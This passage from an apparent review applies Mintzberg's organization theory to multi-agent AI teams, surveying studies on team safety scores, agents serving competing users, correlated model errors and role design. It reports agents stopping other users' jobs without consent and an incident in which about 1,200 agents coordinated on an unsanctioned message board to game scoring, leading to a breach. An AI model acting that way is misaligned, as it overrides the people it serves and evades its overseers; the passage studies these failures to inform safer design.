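A team's structure seems to matter less than who is responsible for safety. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, with flat, hierarchical and other structures, and found that the gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on team size or structure.

Srinivasan and colleagues had agents write consulting proposals for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like predatory lending or evading sanctions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the proposals from 1 to 7 on eight ethical dimensions taken from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well produced the highest scores.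 Opus 4.7 also showed a gap between teams and a single agent, while the other models' gaps were smaller.

The flat teams had eleven agents, and the hierarchical teams had twelve, with a partner who delegated through four managers. When Opus 4.7 was prompted to put business first, the flat teams scored 0.81 points below a single agent and the hierarchical teams 0.95 below. But more than half of the single-agent runs had no score. In the four scenarios with complete data, the hierarchical teams scored higher than the flat ones, at 0.51 points below a single agent compared with 0.68. A designer can't conclude from this that either structure is safer.

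### When each agent serves a different user

All of these teams served one client. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they are peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings where users compete for something scarce:

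- Researchers share a budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers each want a fix included before a software release, and there isn't time for all of them.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to fit them in.
- Friends place a group food order or book a trip, and one of them has a particular request.

The researchers compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and the table shows the results for two. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible. The third gives the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

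| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honored the friend's request about twice as often as separate agents did. It also did better on the nine requests that involved safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

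Many agents in the larger token-budget teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents to 1.6. With GPT-5.6-sol, the number of active agents rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 4. The 1/*N* model of bystanders would predict a constant number, so Sonnet 5 did worse than that. The larger teams also had different jobs from the smaller ones, so size may not be the only cause.

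Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 did better when its agents could not message each other (81.0 percent) than when they could (69.5 percent), probably because they could still read shared patient notes. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the friend's request, but the message had reached its context window in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

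Different remedies worked in different settings. For the token budget, adding a lead helped teams of every size, and when the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, written instructions, including a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent reached 84.3 percent, but without those instructions. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 45.5 percent for simply rerunning them.

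### Coordination doesn't settle whose work comes first

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict, in which their goals differ. An unread message is an example of miscoordination that a better procedure can fix. The token budget also involves conflict, because no procedure can fit every researcher's jobs into it.

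GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. Whether the interference was a failure therefore depends on whether it is judged by the group's total score or by its effect on the researcher whose job was stopped or shrunk. The lead that ranked jobs by value had the same effect in a more orderly way, and it worked because Paliskara and colleagues had decided what each job was worth. They note that agents who meet in a shared workspace may have no lead.

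Mintzberg's mechanisms mostly assume that somebody has already settled whose goals come first, or has the authority to. Contracts and politics, which other writers have added to his list, deal with conflicting goals more directly. Suppose each of six city districts sends its own agent to review the bridges, and each agent wants its own district's bridges repaired first. A shared rating scale would make their ratings comparable, but each agent could also use it to work out how bad its bridges have to look to get priority. The city would need independent inspectors and a council with the authority to make five of the districts wait.

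## Which differences between agents and employees limit the transfer?

Mintzberg's theory transfers best where it depends on limited attention, which agents also have, and worst where it depends on what people want for themselves. Any mechanism that relies on one worker to catch another's mistakes is weaker with agents than with employees, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that designers should borrow from organization science, but only the principles that suit the way language models behave. They call a principle *H* constructive if it improves a system *S* more than some baseline principle *H*₀ does, on average over a set of tasks:

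E[*R*(*S*; *H*)] > E[*R*(*S*; *H*₀)]

where *R* measures performance. By this definition, success in companies doesn't count in a principle's favor until the principle also helps agents. Their comparison of the two kinds of organization includes these differences:

| | Company | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | Management | The user or provider |
| What sets the incentives | Contracts, the visibility of the work, the balance of risk and reward | A reward function, which scores what agents do |
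| Who oversees it | Directors or trustees | The platform's creators, following regulations |
| What determines the structure | Strategy, size, environment | The task and engineering limits |

A designer should add specialized agents only if the benefit outweighs the added risk of coordination failures. A growing team can benefit from scale, as a growing firm does, but it also takes more work to monitor. Designers can manage agents from the inside, through prompts and discussion, or from the outside, through further training and checks. Xian and colleagues suggest copying organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. One habit of these organizations is a reluctance to simplify, which for a coding agent could mean running a change before accepting it.

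This position paper relies on reasoning and other people's findings instead of an experiment. It warns that a team of agents can't simply copy the structure of the human organization it imitates. We have to examine the differences between agents and employees one at a time to find out which parts of Mintzberg's theory apply to agents.

### Interests and careers

The five pulls depend on people's interests. Mintzberg thought Professional Bureaucracy was fashionable partly because operators gain influence and autonomy when others regard their work as professional. An agent gains no salary or promotion from being called an expert. Among agents with a single owner, this part of the theory mostly fails, and a bad structure is more likely to result from the designer's mistake than from a power struggle.

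But the companies behind the agents still have their own interests. Xian and colleagues describe systems in which a user's agent passes tasks to agents run by software providers. These providers bundle their services and limit the information they share for commercial reasons. Such a provider resembles a division head who wants a self-contained unit.

Scoring can also give agents something to pursue. *Harder Than the Task* mentions a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Mintzberg's account of ambition does not apply to these agents, because they had no careers to advance, but his doubts about managing divisions by numerical targets still seem to apply.

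Employees' interests also explain much of the control in a Machine Bureaucracy. Mintzberg argued that this control serves to keep out uncertainty and to contain the conflict that comes from dull work and sharp divisions between departments. The Canadian restaurant chain Murray's kept out uncertainty with printed cards that told its chefs which cutter to use and where to put the parsley, so that scrambled eggs tasted the same in Toronto and Sudbury. A foreman at Ford illustrates the second purpose. He looked at his watch all the time, toured his line about every hour and wouldn't let workers leave early on a Friday. A team of agents may well need standard procedures like those on the cards, but it has less need for close supervision to keep its members working.

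### Training that everyone shares

Agents running on the same model don't differ in expertise the way a surgeon and an anesthesiologist do, except through their instructions and documents. They may also be less predictable than trained professionals. Xian and colleagues cite 2025 research in which agents had trouble staying consistent in their roles over a long conversation.

Dochkina (2026) argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that fixed roles copy a human limitation, because a person needs retraining to change specialty while a model can switch from architect to analyst without it. In one test, teams of eight agents either kept fixed roles or chose their own, and another model rated their work on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Teams running on GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones.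 The gain for Claude is small, and the GLM-5 result suggests that assigned roles still help some models.

Standardizing skills can still give every agent the same methods, but it is less useful for bringing different expertise into a team. Training also doesn't give agents the power it gives human professionals. A hospital manager can't retrain a surgeon who disagrees, which is one reason surgeons control so much of their own work. A designer can rewrite an agent's instructions in a minute, so the only remaining reason to give an agent autonomy is that it makes better decisions than its supervisor would.

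### Shared mistakes

A second review is useful only if the second reviewer doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Agents are more likely than people to make the same mistakes as each other, so they are less likely to benefit from the extra rounds of review in a tall hierarchy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so models' errors may become more alike as the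 models improve.

Guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a comparison with people. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

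where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent.

People also share mistakes, but fewer than AI models do. On three sets of sentences, samples of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison may make people look slightly better than they are, because the answer most annotators chose was counted as correct. Surgeons from the same school might also be more alike than these annotators.

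An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies, but it helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not achieve much. If two agents wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at the rate

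*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two agents each wrongly approve 10 percent of the bad bridge reviews. If their errors were independent, both would approve 1 percent of the bad reviews. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both would approve 4.2 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce that to 3.3 percent, while halving each agent's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0 percent.

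Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations for pairs from the same family of models and pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. It therefore seems better to choose a reviewer based on how accurate it is than on who made it.

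A reviewer that is less accurate than the worker also tends to underrate the worker, because it can't recognize a right answer to a question that it gets wrong itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges and found that each tended to overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones.

Different models can still be useful together, because models that share many mistakes may not all fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models failed together on about 5 percent of a set of mathematics problems. But each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models, so a team that could always recognize the right answer would have scored 100 percent on those questions.

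Review by colleagues is therefore a weaker safeguard. Standardized outputs are more reliable if ordinary software checks them, because a program that tests whether a calculation adds up doesn't make the same mistakes as a language model.

### Deference to instructions and criticism

Mintzberg's managers worry about employees who resist them, whereas language models are often too accommodating. For example, writing agents hedged the laptop reports that a manager had criticized, and teams of agents watered down their expert's view.

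An agent's compliance is particularly risky when its supervisor is the weaker model. The supervisor will reject some correct work because it would have made a mistake there itself, and a compliant worker may then spoil the work, whereas an experienced surgeon would refuse to change it. Direct supervision still works for assigning work but is less reliable for correcting it. Mutual adjustment is also less reliable, because it needs members who don't give in when they are right.

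Deference isn't reliable enough to replace other controls either. The 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board did not defer to their designers. An agent may defer to a colleague's criticism and still break a rule to raise its score, so the software should enforce important limits.

### Limited context and memory

Herbert Simon's point about attention applies almost unchanged to agents. Neither a manager nor an orchestrator can read everything, so both need summaries and a limited number of subordinates. Agents may also use a long record badly even when it fits in the context window. Xian and colleagues cite studies in which models became less sensitive to their context over long tasks and got lost in their own earlier steps.

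Mintzberg's claim that organizations formalize as they age depends on employees carrying experience from one job to the next. Agents keep experience only if somebody stores it and puts it back into the context window. When Dochkina let 16 Claude agents choose their roles, they took on 115 different roles across ten tasks and never settled into positions. In another setup, software kept a skill profile for each agent and assigned work accordingly, and the roles became fairly stable. A team's age should therefore affect how formalized it becomes only where the designer has built a memory for the team.

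Seeing current work may also help agents coordinate more than knowing past roles does. Dochkina gave one group of agents the history of everyone's roles in earlier tasks but didn't let them see what the others were currently doing. They often duplicated each other's roles and scored 0.503. Agents that worked in turn and could read all finished contributions to the current task scored 0.724.

### Copying, rolling back and replaying

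A designer can copy an agent, with its instructions and everything in its context window, as often as the budget allows, while a company takes years to train a replacement for its best engineer. Xian and colleagues note that agents created with a shared long-term memory have no exact human equivalent.

Mintzberg's objection that a Simple Structure depends too much on its chief is weaker for agents, because the designer can restart a crashed orchestrator from a saved record. Dochkina ran a similar test, removing a central agent from a team of 32, and quality recovered within one round. But every agent in that team was connected to every other, so the team depended far less on the central agent than a Simple Structure depends on its chief. Restarting also won't help if the orchestrator crashed because of a flaw that all its copies share.

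Being able to roll back work makes output standards more practical, because a team that discovers a failure late can return to the state before the mistake and try again. A team can roll back a draft or a program, but not an email that has already reached a customer.

A designer can replay the same job many times with a flat team of agents and a hierarchical one, a comparison that companies can rarely make.

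### Why not search for the best structure?

If team structures are that easy to test, a designer could let a program search for the best one instead of relying on theories of organization. *Design and Tuning of Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) describes a method that varies and selects team structures, using earlier results to decide what to try next. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the structures it found did better on average than a single agent and a hand-designed team, but on a tabular-data benchmark they were only competitive.

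Other systems choose a structure for each job. In *MANTA* (2026), a planner picks the team's size, its roles and who communicates with whom. After the first round, an auditor looks for problems in how the agents worked together, without judging their answer, and the system can revise the structure once. The system also saves lessons about structure for later jobs. The planner and auditor are much like Mintzberg's technostructure.

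Search has the advantage that it doesn't depend on agents resembling people. Distributed computing, the other rival to organization theory, shares this advantage, but a person still has to work out how its principles apply. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) points out that researchers typically test search methods with a single model, so the main doubt is whether the structures they find would suit other models and other kinds of task. A designer who changes models might have to search again.

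Searching can also take many runs. Trying even the 512 simplest combinations of Mintzberg's design parameters on 100 tasks each would take 51,200. A good search needs far fewer, but it still needs a reliable way to score the results. A city can't easily score a report on its bridges, since it may not find out for years whether the agents ranked them correctly.

An idea close to Mintzberg's configuration hypothesis, that the parts of a structure must fit one another, has appeared in this research, apparently independently. *Topological Coherence for Self-evolving Multi-agent Systems* (2026) observes that a program can change agents' responsibilities without changing their abilities, their handoffs or the memory they may use to match. It proposes deriving all of these from the same description of tasks and tools. This suggests that theory could help by ruling out combinations that aren't worth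 testing.

### Do agents use the organization around them?

Agents often work inside an organization that already has rules, managers and channels. *Harder Than the Task* describes an employee who must determine service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, a consultant and former employees, and some of them conflict or are confidential. The paper calls this organizational difficulty, as opposed to technical difficulty, and argues that an agent can be good at handling one but not the other.

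Only 118 of 522 prominent AI benchmarks, or 23 percent, include any of six features of organizational work. The share has risen from 1 of 49 benchmarks before 2023 to 42 of 129 in 2026.

The 27 benchmarks that involve authority all test formal authority, such as a written policy or a required approval. None tests the influence of people who know the most but hold no rank. Only four benchmarks include colleagues who have knowledge the agent needs. These figures are approximate because a language model classified each benchmark from its published description, which may omit details of the tasks.

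We don't know how well agents recognize and use the mechanisms they are given. τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark whose lead author also worked on *Harder Than the Task*, provides some relevant evidence. Agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a user through steps than when they acted alone. This shows that depending on someone else makes the work harder, but not whether an agent would notice that a purchase needs a manager's approval.

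The researchers also separate capability from conduct. An agent may understand who has to approve a purchase and still go around them. Setting up the message board took considerable organizing skill, but it broke the rules. Mintzberg could assume that most employees know roughly who their boss is and what happens if they ignore the boss. A designer of agent teams should test for both capability and conduct.

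### Structures that would be too costly for people

Some differences make new structures possible. If agents don't get bored, a designer can have the efficiency of a Machine Bureaucracy without its cycle of boredom and tighter control, much as Mintzberg expected from automation. Matrix structures and constant reorganization are hard on people but may be easier on agents that have no position to defend.

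In Dochkina's most successful arrangement, which would make little sense in an office, sixteen agents work in a fixed order. Each reads all the earlier agents' output, invents a role for itself or decides to contribute nothing, and passes the work on. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875, compared with 0.767 for a team whose coordinator assigned the roles. Two other models showed similar gains.

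The comparison doesn't show that free choice of roles was the reason, because the agents also differed in what they could see. Agents under the coordinator worked at the same time and couldn't see each other's contributions, while agents in the sequence could see all the work finished before their turn. A fairer test would assign roles in advance to agents working in sequence. The tasks were also invented for the experiment, and a language model graded the results.

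Agent teams still have some drawbacks. The sequence takes sixteen calls one after another, while the coordinator's team needs only two steps. In a separate test, teams of 256 agents did no better than teams of 64 but cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45 percent of the agents in the largest teams contributed nothing. Extra copies of an agent are also less useful than extra people if the copies share most of their mistakes.

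A structure that changes for every job is also harder to inspect. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where flexible teams could put more agents on difficult cases but would make it harder to audit the system and reproduce its results, both of which safe use requires. If a hospital's agents reorganized themselves for each patient and one missed a tumor, the hospital would first have to find out which agent had been responsible for looking.
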